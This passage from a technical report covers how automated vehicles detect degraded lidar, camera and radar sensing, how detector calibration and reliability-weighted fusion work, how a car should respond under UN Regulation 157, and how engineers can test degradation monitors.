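| Single score | 0.8 out of 1 | become more cautious as the score falls | direction and distance |
| Reliability map | 0.9 to the left, 0.3 ahead | rely on another sensor ahead | distance |
| Range with a miss rate | ahead: a car at 89 m, 2% missed | compare the range with the stopping distance | ranges for objects nobody tested |

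A flag is the easiest format to test, but setting its threshold low makes the car discard useful data, and setting it high leaves mild degradation unreported.

Becker and colleagues suggest that their single score for camera images could trigger a new exposure, extra image processing or a switch to another detection model. These responses need only a rough estimate of how degraded the image is. The score is less suitable for setting the vehicle's speed, because it does not predict missed objects.

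A single score can also hide a local problem. If a lidar covers 120 degrees and dirt blocks 5 degrees straight ahead, the average reliability is still 96%. At 100 m, the blocked part is almost 9 m wide, enough to hide more than two lanes. A reliability map shows where the problem is, but a value of 0.3 in it could mean that 30% of the light gets through, that the lidar detects 30% of objects, or only that a neural network produced 0.3.

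The range format is the most useful for planning and the hardest to get right. Engineers have to measure the range for several kinds of object, and a range that is too high is the kind of misleading information that integrity methods try to prevent. A practical compromise is to report ranges for a few reference objects, such as a dark car and a pedestrian, and to set a flag when the monitor's estimate is uncertain so that the planner ignores those ranges.

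### What the interface standards provide

Standards for sensor data already cover much of this information. The ISO 23150 series describes the data that sensors send to the unit that combines them. In June 2026, eight parts, including a new part 20, replaced the single-volume edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023).

Part 20 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026) separates sensor performance from sensor health. Performance covers rain, fog, snow and particles in the air, as well as dirt, condensation and scratches on the sensor. The standard classifies performance into several measurement ranges and marks it as relevant to the vehicle's safety concept. Health applies to the sensor as a whole and includes aspects such as operation, defects and cleaning. A third interface covers the sensor's position and alignment. A vehicle that reads only the health data could therefore receive a good report from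 a lidar with a dirty cover.

Other computers in the vehicle can also send weather or road information to a sensor, and a monitor inside the sensor could use it to set how much evidence of degradation to require.

Two documents from AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that standardises vehicle software, come close to the range format. *Requirements on Automated Driving Interfaces* (2021) gives the currently estimated detection range as an example of the changing performance values that sensors should report. The data types in *Specification of Sensor Interfaces* (2024) include performance segments with horizontal and vertical angles, detection ranges, reference targets, recognisable object types, blockage status and reasons for a reduced field of view. NVIDIA's DriveOS software has similar structures for radar, covering blockage, health and the performance of each segment.

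The number in a detection range field can be wrong, and two suppliers can define it differently. In the example, 105 m and 89 m are both correct detection ranges for the same lidar, but at different detection probabilities. The supplier and the vehicle manufacturer need to agree on the reference object, the detection probability, and whether that probability applies to a pulse, a scan or a longer period.

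The ISO series also excludes raw data. Many fusion models take whole images and point clouds as input, so their designers have to find their own way to attach performance information to those data.

### Why a missed object has no score

A detection model attaches a confidence value to each object it reports. This detector confidence cannot replace a report of sensor confidence, which describes how well the sensor can measure, even in a direction where it has detected nothing. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, the model reports no box around the pedestrian and therefore no score.

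Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that a missed object leaves no trace while the car is driving. When they tested a camera model and kept every box with a score above 0.001, 11–18% of objects still had no matching box, so no choice of threshold could recover those objects.

They also cite an earlier test by Oksuz and colleagues, who trained a model on one driving dataset and tested it on another. The model missed 58% of the objects, but only 13% of its detections were wrong. Someone who looked only at the detections would have thought the model fairly reliable.

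### Expected calibration error

Detector confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the boxes into bins by score, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct boxes in each bin, and averages the gaps with more weight on fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |share correct − average confidence|

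Suppose a model reports 100 boxes:

| Bin | Boxes | Average confidence | Correct boxes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 60 | 0.90 | 48 (80%) | 0.10 |
| Medium scores | 40 | 0.60 | 26 (65%) | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the ECE doesn't distinguish between these errors. It also covers only the 100 boxes, so it doesn't reflect missed objects. The model found 74 objects. The ECE is 0.08 whether the scene contained 80 objects and the model missed 6, or fog hid another 68 and the model missed half of the 148 present.

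### Detector calibration in bad weather

Mahin and colleagues also measured the ECE of their five camera models, all trained on clear daytime images. They counted a box as correct if it had the right class and the area it shared with the true box was more than 50% of the two boxes' combined area. The table shows each model's ECE and the share of buses it found.

| Model | ECE, clear | ECE, rain | Buses found, clear | Buses found, rain |
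|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 49% | 29% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.016 | 55% | 33% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.016 | 57% | 39% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.284 | 58% | 40% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.548 | 37% | 27% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) of Faster R-CNN rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. DETR's ECE rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. The three YOLO models stayed below 0.03 in all conditions, and their ECE was slightly lower in rain than in clear weather.

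A model could have low calibration error and still miss many objects. At night, YOLOv8n found only 9% of the buses, yet its ECE was 0.014, lower than in clear weather. Faster R-CNN was poorly calibrated but found more of the buses in rain than YOLOv8n did. It also kept 80% of its clear-weather mAP on average across the four bad conditions, the highest share of the five models.

Part of the difference in ECE between models could come from how many low-scoring boxes the test includes. Suppose a model reports 900 boxes with an average score of 0.01, of which 1% are correct, and 100 boxes with an average score of 0.8, of which 60% are correct. The ECE is 0.02 over all 1,000 boxes, but it is 0.20 over the 100 boxes that a car might act on. Taylor and colleagues cite Kuzucu and colleagues, who found that common tests measure calibration and accuracy on different sets of boxes. They recommend measuring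 both on the boxes the deployed system would keep.

### What recalibration repairs

Recalibration replaces a model's raw scores with values that better match how often the model is right. If boxes scored 0.8 are correct only 55% of the time in rain, the software can change 0.8 to 0.55. Isotonic regression, a common method, learns such a mapping from labelled data and never maps a higher raw score to a lower new one.

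This makes the scores more useful for fusion and planning, but it does not add or move any boxes. In tests by Kuzucu and colleagues in simulated fog, isotonic regression lowered a calibration error that also accounts for box position from 18.5% to 10.0%. The fog still made box positions less accurate.

Lowering the score threshold can recover some missed objects but also causes more false alarms. Taylor and colleagues chose thresholds with conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits the average share of missed objects. With 100 labelled images and a limit of 20%, for instance, the method selects the highest threshold at which the average miss rate on those images is no more than 19.2%. The 0.8-percentage-point margin allows for the limited number of images.

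On DAWN, a set of real traffic images in bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions gave a miss rate of 25% in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand brought the miss rate to about 19% in each, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On the driving dataset BDD100K, a threshold chosen on clear days gave a miss rate of 28–36% at night. Night-time thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for each one.

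The 20% limit applies to the average over images like those used to choose the threshold. It is not a guarantee for any particular pedestrian, and it may not hold in a kind of fog that is missing from the labelled images.

Taylor and colleagues therefore propose choosing directly how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed object. If that number is λ, the software should keep a box when its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% at λ = 10. This rule needs accurate probabilities. The estimates were accurate on BDD100K, with an average error of 0.11 percentage points. In the DAWN fog images, however, 17% of the boxes with estimated probabilities near 9.1% were real. These estimates were too low, so the software would discard some boxes just below 9.1% that were worth keeping.

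### How RAF weights a camera's data

A reliability map can also help before the detection model produces any boxes. Reliability-weighted fusion uses the map to give less weight to data from degraded parts of a sensor's view while keeping the rest. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) does this for a camera added to an existing lidar–radar detection model.

No ready-made labels exist for the reliability of each pixel, so the researchers label each whole recording as clean, mixed, or fully covered by snow, rain or fog. A neural network then compares features from the lidar and radar with camera features at the same place in the image. Training pushes their similarity towards 1 in clean images and towards 0 in fully covered ones. To allow for small alignment errors, the method takes the best match in a five-by-five window on the camera's feature grid.

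Applied to a mixed image, the comparison gives high values where the camera still has a clear view and low values where snow or water covers it. These values serve as labels for a second, smaller network, which learns to estimate reliability from the camera alone. On the road only this smaller network has to run. Its output, between 0 and 1, scales the camera features:

scaled feature = feature × (0.2 + 0.8 × reliability)

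A feature with a reliability of 0.5 keeps 60% of its strength, and a completely unreliable one keeps 20%.

Park and colleagues tested two lidar–radar models on K-Radar, a dataset recorded in varied weather. The table gives the better model's bird's-eye-view average precision for cars.

| Camera image | Lidar and radar only | Camera added, no weighting | Camera added, RAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
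| Partly covered | 78.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| Fully covered | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |

The weighting helps most clearly in partly covered images, where the unweighted camera slightly lowers the score and the weighted one raises it by 3.7 points. When snow or rain covers the whole image, the camera has nothing useful to add, and RAF only keeps it from lowering the score. Over the whole test set, the weaker model gained the most from RAF. Its bird's-eye-view score rose from 64.5 to 71.0 and its three-dimensional score from 35.8 to 43.2.

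The labels were essential. When Park and colleagues let the network learn its weights only from whether the final detections were right, the better model's overall score was 76.4, below the 78.6 it scored without weighting. With the reliability labels and the search window, it scored 82.0. A network can therefore produce a plausible reliability map without having learned which pixels are reliable.

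RAF estimates reliability only for the camera. Park and colleagues leave lidar and radar to future work.

### How variance-guided fusion weights both sensors

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) weights both camera and lidar. Its model, VG-SAF, turns sensor data directly into a path for the car. To create the model's labels, software adds one of eight camera faults (such as mud on the lens) or five lidar faults (such as a blocked wedge of the view) to clean data, and records how badly each cell of the image or point cloud is damaged. This damage value, M, runs from 0 for untouched to 1 for destroyed.

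The network learns to predict a variance for each cell, which should be higher where the data are less reliable. For most of the network's outputs, the training target is:

variance of damaged cell = variance of clean cell × exp(3M)

A half-damaged cell should have about 4.5 times its clean variance, and a destroyed one about 20 times. During driving, VG-SAF uses the predicted variances in two ways.

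It first weakens the features in each cell by multiplying them by exp(−g × variance), where g is a positive number that the model learns. If g were 0.5, features would keep 61% of their strength in a cell with a variance of 1 and 5% in a cell with a variance of 6.

It then assigns each sensor a share of the total weight. For each sensor, it takes the 25th percentile of the cells' variances, so a small patch of mud does not greatly reduce the camera's share. After scaling by another learned number, the sensor with the lower value gets the larger share. The two shares add up to 100%, and neither can fall below 15%. Each cell's final weight is its own factor multiplied by its sensor's share.

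Tao and colleagues tested the model in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. TransFuser, the comparison model, uses the same basic networks but does not estimate reliability.

| Damaged data | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
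| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The gains of 8.5 to 13.7 points are promising, but there were only three runs, and the scores varied between them by 5 to 7 points (one standard deviation). Most of the benefit seems to come from dividing trust between the sensors. With both sensors about half damaged, the typical error in the planned path was up to 1.3 m without weighting, about 0.4 m with the trust shares alone and about 0.3 m with both steps.

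Tao and colleagues did not compare their method with other fusion methods designed for damaged data. Their driving tests used the same 13 kinds of fault as the training, although on new routes and with some damage that was more severe. Real dirt may look different from these faults and stay in place for longer.

### Where reliability weighting fails

When a signal disappears completely, VG-SAF can no longer identify which cells are still usable. Tao and colleagues recommend adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback for this case. The minimum trust share adds to the problem, because even a dead camera keeps at least 15% of the trust before the model weights individual cells. A simple check for missing input should therefore run before the fusion model and exclude the dead sensor.

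The network can also fail to detect a fault that barely changes its internal features. A shift in the camera's colours raised the average variance by only 10%, while the other 12 faults at least tripled it. The colour shift may have been harmless, but Tao and colleagues did not separately test its effect on driving.

A more serious problem is that the two sensors' variances are not on the same scale. Complete loss of the lidar signal raised its variance to 58 times the clean level and cut its trust share by 0.47. The same fault in the camera raised its variance to 38 times the clean level but cut its share by only 0.11. As Tao and colleagues degraded both sensors further, the model relied less on the lidar and more on the camera, even though the camera was also getting worse.

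Shares that add up to 1 show only which sensor is better, not whether both are bad. VG-SAF has a separate uncertainty value for the planned path that is meant to rise when both are bad, but it is a single number for the whole path. Reporting sensor performance in a common physical unit would address both problems. If the camera and the lidar each reported how far ahead they could detect the same pedestrian with a 2% miss rate, the fusion model could compare them fairly, and the planner could determine when neither distance was long enough to stop.

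## How the vehicle should respond to degraded sensing

When the reported detection range is shorter than the car's stopping distance, the car has to recover range by cleaning the sensor or relying on another one, or reduce the range it needs by slowing down and avoiding certain manoeuvres. If these measures are not enough, a driver has to take over or the car has to stop.

| Response | What the monitor has to provide | Main drawback |
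|---|---|---|
| Clean the sensor | whether the loss is on the cover or in the air | takes seconds and wets the cover |
| Rely more on other sensors | each sensor's performance in the same unit | the others may have the same problem |
| Slow down | current detection range, with little delay | other traffic may be much faster |
| Restrict manoeuvres | detection range to the sides and rear | the car may be unable to leave its lane |
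| Hand over to a driver | a warning at least 10 seconds ahead | the driver may not be ready |
| Stop in a safe place | which sensors can still guide the car there | a stationary car is itself an obstacle |

The car does not have to try these responses in order. In a fog bank it should slow down at once, because washing the sensor cover won't help.

### Cleaning the sensor

Cleaning systems usually spray washer fluid and then remove what is left with air, a wiper or electricity, according to *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation*. Wipers remove the most dirt, but their cost, appearance and durability are concerns. Electrical systems either shake drops off with a vibrating element or use a voltage to change the drops' shape. They act on leftover water, so they are unlikely to remove dried mud by themselves.

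The one-second jets of water and air in that South Korean study take two seconds, during which the example car travels 60 m. A second wash doubles that distance. Washing also wets the cover and, judging by Trierweiler's sprayed plate, this could temporarily halve the lidar's range. It would be safer to slow down first, or to wash one sensor at a time while the others keep working.

How well the cover came clean depended most on the type of dirt, then on its concentration, and then on its dryness. A car can control only the dryness, by washing the cover before the dirt dries. This favours a low threshold for cleaning, because a needless wash only uses some fluid and weakens sensing for a few seconds.

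The study measured the cleaned area, which is a poor guide to how much range the sensor recovers. When the researchers put dirt on a working lidar, the strength of the received signal varied widely with the dirt's position. For cameras, Sabry and colleagues tested an air jet in rain and found that it restored less than half of the lost detections.

The monitor therefore has to measure the result of each wash. If the share of light passing through the cover rises from 70% to 95%, the example car's range in clear air recovers from 105 m to about 142 m. If the reading stays at 70% after two washes, the cause may be a scratch, dried dirt or the weather, and the car needs another response.

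### Relying more on other sensors

Giving more weight to radar or a camera is quick and does not disturb traffic, but it helps only if that sensor can do the degraded sensor's job. If the lidar can detect a stopped car at 42 m and the radar can do so at 120 m with an acceptable miss rate, the vehicle can rely on the longer distance. It cannot do so if the radar has trouble distinguishing the stopped car from a bridge or guardrail. The monitor also has to check that the same weather has not degraded the replacement sensor.

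### Matching speed to detection range

To avoid hitting a stationary object, the car has to stop within its detection range. If it travels at speed v, reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s², it needs a range of:

R = 0.5v + v² / 10

Solving for the speed gives:

v = √(6.25 + 10R) − 2.5

Here R is in metres and v in metres per second. The range equation gives a detection distance of 42 m for the example car's lidar in fog with a visibility of about 100 m, so the highest safe speed is 18.1 m/s (65 km/h).

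If the car instead assumes its clear-air range of 150 m, it keeps driving at 30 m/s. When a stationary object appears at 42 m, the car travels 15 m before it starts to brake and has 27 m left. It hits the object at √(30² − 2 × 5 × 27) ≈ 25 m/s, or 90 km/h. Even if it braked at 8 m/s², it would hit the object at about 22 m/s.

| Condition | Detection range | Highest safe speed | Impact speed if the car drives at 30 m/s |
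|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, clean cover | 150 m | 131 km/h | none |
| Clear air, film passing 70% | 105 m | 108 km/h | none |
| Rain, same film | 88 m | 98 km/h | 13 m/s |
| Fog, clean cover | 42 m | 65 km/h | 25 m/s |
| Same fog, darker object | 30 m | 54 km/h | 27 m/s |

At these ranges, the lidar detects the target on half of its pulses. Requiring detection on 98% of pulses shortens the range in fog to about 39 m and lowers the safe speed to 63 km/h. The choice of object has a larger effect, as the last row shows, and a slippery road has a larger effect still. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the safe speed for the 42 m range is 52 km/h.

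The car needs 57 m to slow from 30 m/s (108 km/h) to 65 km/h if it brakes at 5 m/s², and 143 m if it brakes at 2 m/s². A monitor that averages its data over ten seconds would add 300 m to either distance. The car should therefore start to slow when it detects the edge of a fog bank, before its sensing range has fallen.

A similar calculation appears to underlie *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads such as motorways. It sets a minimum forward detection range for each top speed the manufacturer declares, for example 75 m for 90 km/h and 150 m for 130 km/h. For top speeds of 70 km/h and above, the minimum is within 3 m of the distance the formula above gives. For top speeds of up to 60 km/h, it is 46 m, about 10 m more than the formula gives for 60 km/h.

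The table applies to the detection range the manufacturer declares, but the regulation recognises that a car will not always achieve that range. When it does not, the system has to adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking ability, so that it can still stop behind a stationary vehicle.

### Restricting manoeuvres

Some manoeuvres, such as lane changes, need more detection range than staying in the lane, because the car has to know whether a faster vehicle is approaching from behind. If it detects none, Regulation 157 requires it to assume that one is approaching at the limit of its actual rearward detection range. The assumed speed of that vehicle is the speed limit plus 30 km/h, capped at 160 km/h. The car may change lanes only if the approaching driver could keep a gap of at least one second by braking no harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 s after the car begins to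 cross the line.

On a road with a limit of 130 km/h, the example car would need a rearward range of about 70 m when travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). If it slowed to 65 km/h because of fog, it would need about 144 m, because the assumed vehicle behind it would be closing much faster. Slowing down for poor forward range can therefore rule out lane changes.

This matters most when the car needs to leave the road. For an emergency move onto a hard shoulder, the regulation assumes a much slower approaching vehicle, and the car at 65 km/h needs less than 15 m of rear sensor range. To cross a normal traffic lane first, it would need more than 100 m. In thick fog, a car in the middle lane may be unable to reach the shoulder safely, so it should move to the slow lane while its rear sensors still have enough range.

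This rule's treatment of empty space would also suit other manoeuvres. If a car's sensors don't reach far enough for it to overtake or turn across traffic safely, it should act as if a vehicle were just out of range. To make this possible, the monitor has to report the sensing range in each direction. The UN has since tightened the lane-change rules. An amendment adopted in 2025 limits routine lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

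### Handing over to a driver

A driver who has been doing something else needs time to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. Under Regulation 157, the car keeps driving after it asks the driver to take over. It has to make the request more urgent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, it may begin an automatic stop after 10 seconds, or sooner only if there is a severe failure.

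At 30 m/s, the car travels 300 m in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal target maximum for such a stop, takes another 7.5 seconds and 113 m. The sensors have to support automated driving throughout. If the lidar's range has already fallen to 42 m, the car should slow down as it makes the request, which the regulation allows.

The 10 seconds is a legal minimum, not a measure of how long drivers need. The system may count a driver as available if it has detected two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. These signs show that the driver is awake, but not that they have been watching the road. The car's displays must stop showing films or other distractions when the request begins. Taking hold of the wheel ends the request only if the driver is also attentive, for example by looking at the road ahead.

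Whether a handover helps depends on what degraded the sensing. If dirt on the lidar's cover has shortened its range, a driver behind a clean windscreen can see normally. In dense fog or low sun, the driver may see little better than the camera. This is another reason for the monitor to distinguish signal loss at the cover from signal loss in the air. The regulation also requires the system to control equipment that helps the driver take over, such as wipers, demisters and lights, even if the car's sensors are not behind the windscreen.

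### Stopping without creating a new hazard

Stopping keeps the car from running into things, but other vehicles can still hit it. Suppose the example car stops in its lane in fog, and a driver approaching at 30 m/s sees it from 100 m away. If the driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², they hit the stopped car at about 19 m/s. If the example car had continued at 65 km/h, the gap would have shrunk by only about 32 m before the same driver matched its speed. Driving on slowly to a better place to stop is therefore often safer than stopping in the lane, as long as the remaining sensors support a lower speed.

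Regulation 157 calls the automatic stop a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, such as on a hard shoulder, and turn on its hazard lights. If it cannot change lanes, it stops in its own lane. For this reason, a system may have a top speed above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. But as the lane-change figures show, a car with that ability may still not sense far enough behind itself to use it.

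### What the regulations require on detecting degradation

Regulation 157 requires the system to check continuously for failures and monitor the range of its sensors. The system also has to detect and compensate for environmental conditions that shorten that range. The options the regulation lists are refusing to switch on, handing control back to the driver and slowing down. The manufacturer describes its strategy, which is assessed during the approval process.

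One self-check given as an example in the regulation is whether the system has, since the vehicle started, detected an object at least as far away as the declared range. This would be a weak test on its own. Weather hardly affects returns from retroreflective road signs, so a lidar could pass by detecting a distant sign even if it would miss a dark car. A detection early in the journey would also still count after mud had covered the sensor. The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target" but gives no probability, so the manufacturer and the approval authority have to agree on one.

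The UN's newer rules cover a much wider range of automated vehicles but contain fewer numerical requirements. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved them in two parallel forms in June 2026. One is a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a global technical regulation that each country can choose to put into its own law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

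The UN regulation, which is to become No. 185, is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and on-road monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, says manufacturers must describe the operational design domain, including weather and lighting. The system must detect and respond to objects relevant to its driving, but the draft sets no numerical performance limits.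 It therefore has no equivalent of the range table in Regulation 157, and manufacturers must justify their own limits.

A domain defined only by weather would miss other causes of degraded sensing. If it allows rain up to 10 mm/h, a car with a muddy lidar cover in light drizzle is still inside its domain, although the lidar may have lost half its range. Adding a minimum detection range to the definition would fix this, because the car would then leave its domain whenever the range fell below that minimum, whether the cause was rain, dirt or an ageing laser. The safety case would need evidence that the monitor can measure detection range.

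If a vehicle leaves its domain and nobody takes over, it has to reach what the new rules call a mitigated risk condition. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering organisation SAE, proposes clarifying that this applies equally to systems designed to work without a human fallback. In either case, the system has to aim to stop in a safe place where traffic rules allow it. China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a minimum risk manoeuvre if the person responsible for taking over fails to do so.

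### How cautious the thresholds should be

Engineers can disagree about when the car should respond even if they agree on how degraded its sensors are. Taylor and colleagues point out that a false alarm is usually much less serious than a missed pedestrian or vehicle, which favours caution. The motorway data from Oboril and colleagues support this for brief false alarms.

The argument against a very cautious response is that the car may hardly be usable, and that its slowdowns and stops put other people at risk. A monitor with a very low threshold has the same trade-off as the camera model that Taylor and colleagues tested at night, which could limit its misses only by raising many false alarms.

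Much of the disagreement comes from using one threshold for every response. With separate thresholds, a designer can make the car slow down early without also making it stop often. In the earlier obstacle example, a collision was 1,000 times as bad as a needless slowdown, so the car should slow down when the risk exceeds 0.1%. If a needless stop in a traffic lane is 50 times as bad as a needless slowdown, the car should stop only when the risk exceeds 5%. These ratios are invented, and a stop on a quiet street would be far less harmful than one on a motorway.

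A monitor that reports range makes it easier to respond gradually. If its estimate varies between 95 and 115 m, the safe speed varies only between 102 and 113 km/h. A flag with a threshold of 105 m would keep switching the car between normal driving and a fallback. To avoid repeatedly speeding up and slowing down, the car can slow promptly when the estimate falls and speed up only after it has stayed high for some time.

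False alarms that lead to a full stop are harder to undo. Under Regulation 157, the car may not move off again without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the vehicle.

Reports from the road may also understate the harm from such stops. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the new UN rules, notes that manufacturers must report a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a completed stop in an unsafe place. If regulators judge thresholds by these reports alone, a system that stops too readily could look safer than it is. Manufacturers would need to record where each vehicle stopped, for how long, and whether its sensors were actually degraded.

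## How to test a degradation monitor

To test a degradation monitor, engineers compare its reports with an independent measurement of how well the sensor is working. They first decide what counts as degradation, then produce it, record what the monitor reports and when, and count the errors.

### Defining degradation and counting errors

The most useful definition of degradation depends on what the car needs from the sensor. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) the example car needs 105 m to stop, so its lidar is degraded if it cannot detect the reference target at that distance. At 65 km/h the car needs only 42 m, so the same film of dirt can count as degradation on a motorway but not in a town.

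Engineers can measure the actual range by moving a panel of known reflectivity away from the sensor. They should not calculate it from the signals the monitor uses, because both results could contain the same error. Cases near the limit are the most informative. In clear air, a film that passes 75% of the light leaves a range of 113 m, and one that passes 65% leaves 98 m. Telling these two films apart is much harder than detecting mud that blocks all the light.

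The monitor's reports and the measured range should be timestamped with the same clock. A false alarm is a report of degradation while the range is still sufficient. A miss is a loss of range that the monitor does not report in time. The delay is the time from the loss of range to the report.

The car's stopping distance determines how late the monitor can acceptably report degradation. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 105 m to stop, and a splash blinds its lidar just after a scan showed 150 m of clear road. The car can travel another 45 m before it has to brake, which takes 1.5 seconds, so the test should count any later report as a miss.

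If the monitor reports a range, engineers should count overestimates and underestimates separately, because overestimates are more dangerous. The test for false alarms should include a healthy sensor in difficult conditions, such as bright sun, an empty plain and a wet road.

### Four ways to produce degradation

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Real dirt or water on the cover | how the complete sensor and monitor respond | how often such dirt occurs in traffic |
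| Rain or fog chamber | the response to water in the air, repeatedly | performance in natural rain over long distances |
| Recorded bad-weather drives | real combinations of weather, road and traffic | the actual detection range, unless someone measured it |
| Corruption added by software | the response to thousands of precisely labelled cases | whether a real sensor would produce the same data |

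Real contaminants, like those in *Contaminations on Lidar Sensor Covers*, also affect signals inside the sensor, such as the reflection from the cover. ISO 24650 (ISO, 2024) provides a standard procedure for applying dust, mud, frost, snow, mist and rain, but it is designed for assessing cleaning systems. It covers only how clean the sensor's front surface is, not the sensor's data, so a monitor needs a separate test.

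Standards closer to that purpose are still being prepared. The draft standard ISO/DIS 13228 describes tests of lidar performance. A proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, concerns perception sensors in bad weather and mentions dirt on the sensor surface.

The rainfall setting at a test facility is only a rough guide to the actual rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which a setting of 50 mm/h produced an average of 31 mm/h at CARISSMA, an outdoor rain field, and 39 mm/h at PAVIN, an indoor platform.

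Xia and colleagues also measured the rain in another facility, at 45 points in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long under three nozzles. At a single setting, the average rainfall rate ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h between lengthwise paths. Moving a test target sideways by less than 2 m could more than double the rain in front of it.

The artificial rain also contained too many small, slow drops, which should weaken a laser more than natural rain at the same rainfall rate. Xia and colleagues compared its drop sizes and speeds with over 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain from Zhengzhou, China. The two paths they preferred scored 0.43 and 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match. The natural samples reach only 20 mm/h, so the comparison does not cover whether heavier artificial rain is realistic.

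Changing the nozzles can affect the sensor as much as changing the rain rate. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment in which the number of lidar points on a target fell in medium and heavy rain but partly recovered at 120 mm/h, which the experimenters attributed to a different nozzle arrangement. A monitor that correctly reported the recovery would look wrong if the test compared its reports with the rain rate.

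Recorded drives avoid these problems, but they rarely include the measurement needed for the test, which is how far the lidar could detect a target. The labels that Dreissig and colleagues list for public bad-weather lidar datasets cover vehicle motion, objects, types of surface and weather, but not this distance. Engineers can estimate it by noting how far away each vehicle is when the lidar first detects it, using vehicles that the radar is already tracking. Recorded drives are an important second test because researchers developed and tested most of the degradation estimators in the survey with chamber data.

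### From corruption benchmarks to a fault injection toolkit

Early fault-injection software mostly tested the driving system. Possenti and colleagues cite AVFI, a 2018 tool that injects faults into the sensor data and software of a simulated car. In 2023, Dong and colleagues tested object detection models with 27 kinds of corruption, and *Robo3D* tested lidar models. In 2024, *MultiCorrupt* tested models that combine camera and lidar. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues added artificial dirt to camera images by placing random patches in each cell of a 10 × 10 grid.

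These benchmarks measure how much worse a detection model performs on corrupted data, but not whether or how quickly a monitor reports the corruption.

The toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released in 2026 is better suited to that task. It has 94 fault routines, of which 41 are for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Faults that can vary in strength have four severity levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. The user can set when each fault starts and stops, and the toolkit labels every frame with the fault, its severity and the affected part of the sensor. Engineers can use these labels to calculate the detection rate and delay for each kind of fault. A simulated deposit on the cover keeps the same pattern from frame to frame, as real dirt does.

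Some details of the toolkit could distort a test:

- It leaves two data fields undefined in the false lidar points it adds, so that users can identify them. A learned monitor could detect the undefined fields instead of the fault, so engineers should remove those fields from its input.
- It can increase a fault gradually from mild to extreme, but it records each severity level as a separate burst. Someone who counts bursts would count one gradual fault as four events.
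- In simulated fog, it weakens the lidar returns and deletes those beyond the visibility distance. With an extinction coefficient of 0.03 per metre, that distance is 130 m. The example car's lidar would lose its target at 42 m in such fog, so the simulated point cloud could contain many points that a real lidar would miss.

The toolkit changes finished images, point clouds and radar scans, so it cannot test a monitor that uses raw signals inside the sensor. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the toolkit's severity levels against real degraded sensors. They advise treating results as evidence of sensitivity to faults, not as safety figures.

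### Does simulated degradation predict real results?

In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained detection models on clear recordings from Beijing, then tested them on recordings of real fog and snow and on clear recordings with simulated fog and snow. The table shows the average precision for cars. For the simulated conditions, it uses the simulation whose result was closest to the real one.

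| Sensor and condition | Real | Closest simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, fog | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 22.7 |
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 23.1 |
| Camera, blur from mist or dust | 15.0 | 23.3 |

The simulated fog seems too harsh for lidar and too mild for cameras. In real fog, the lidar model scored almost five times as high as the camera model, but in simulated fog they scored about the same. A designer who relied on the simulation could misjudge which sensor to trust.

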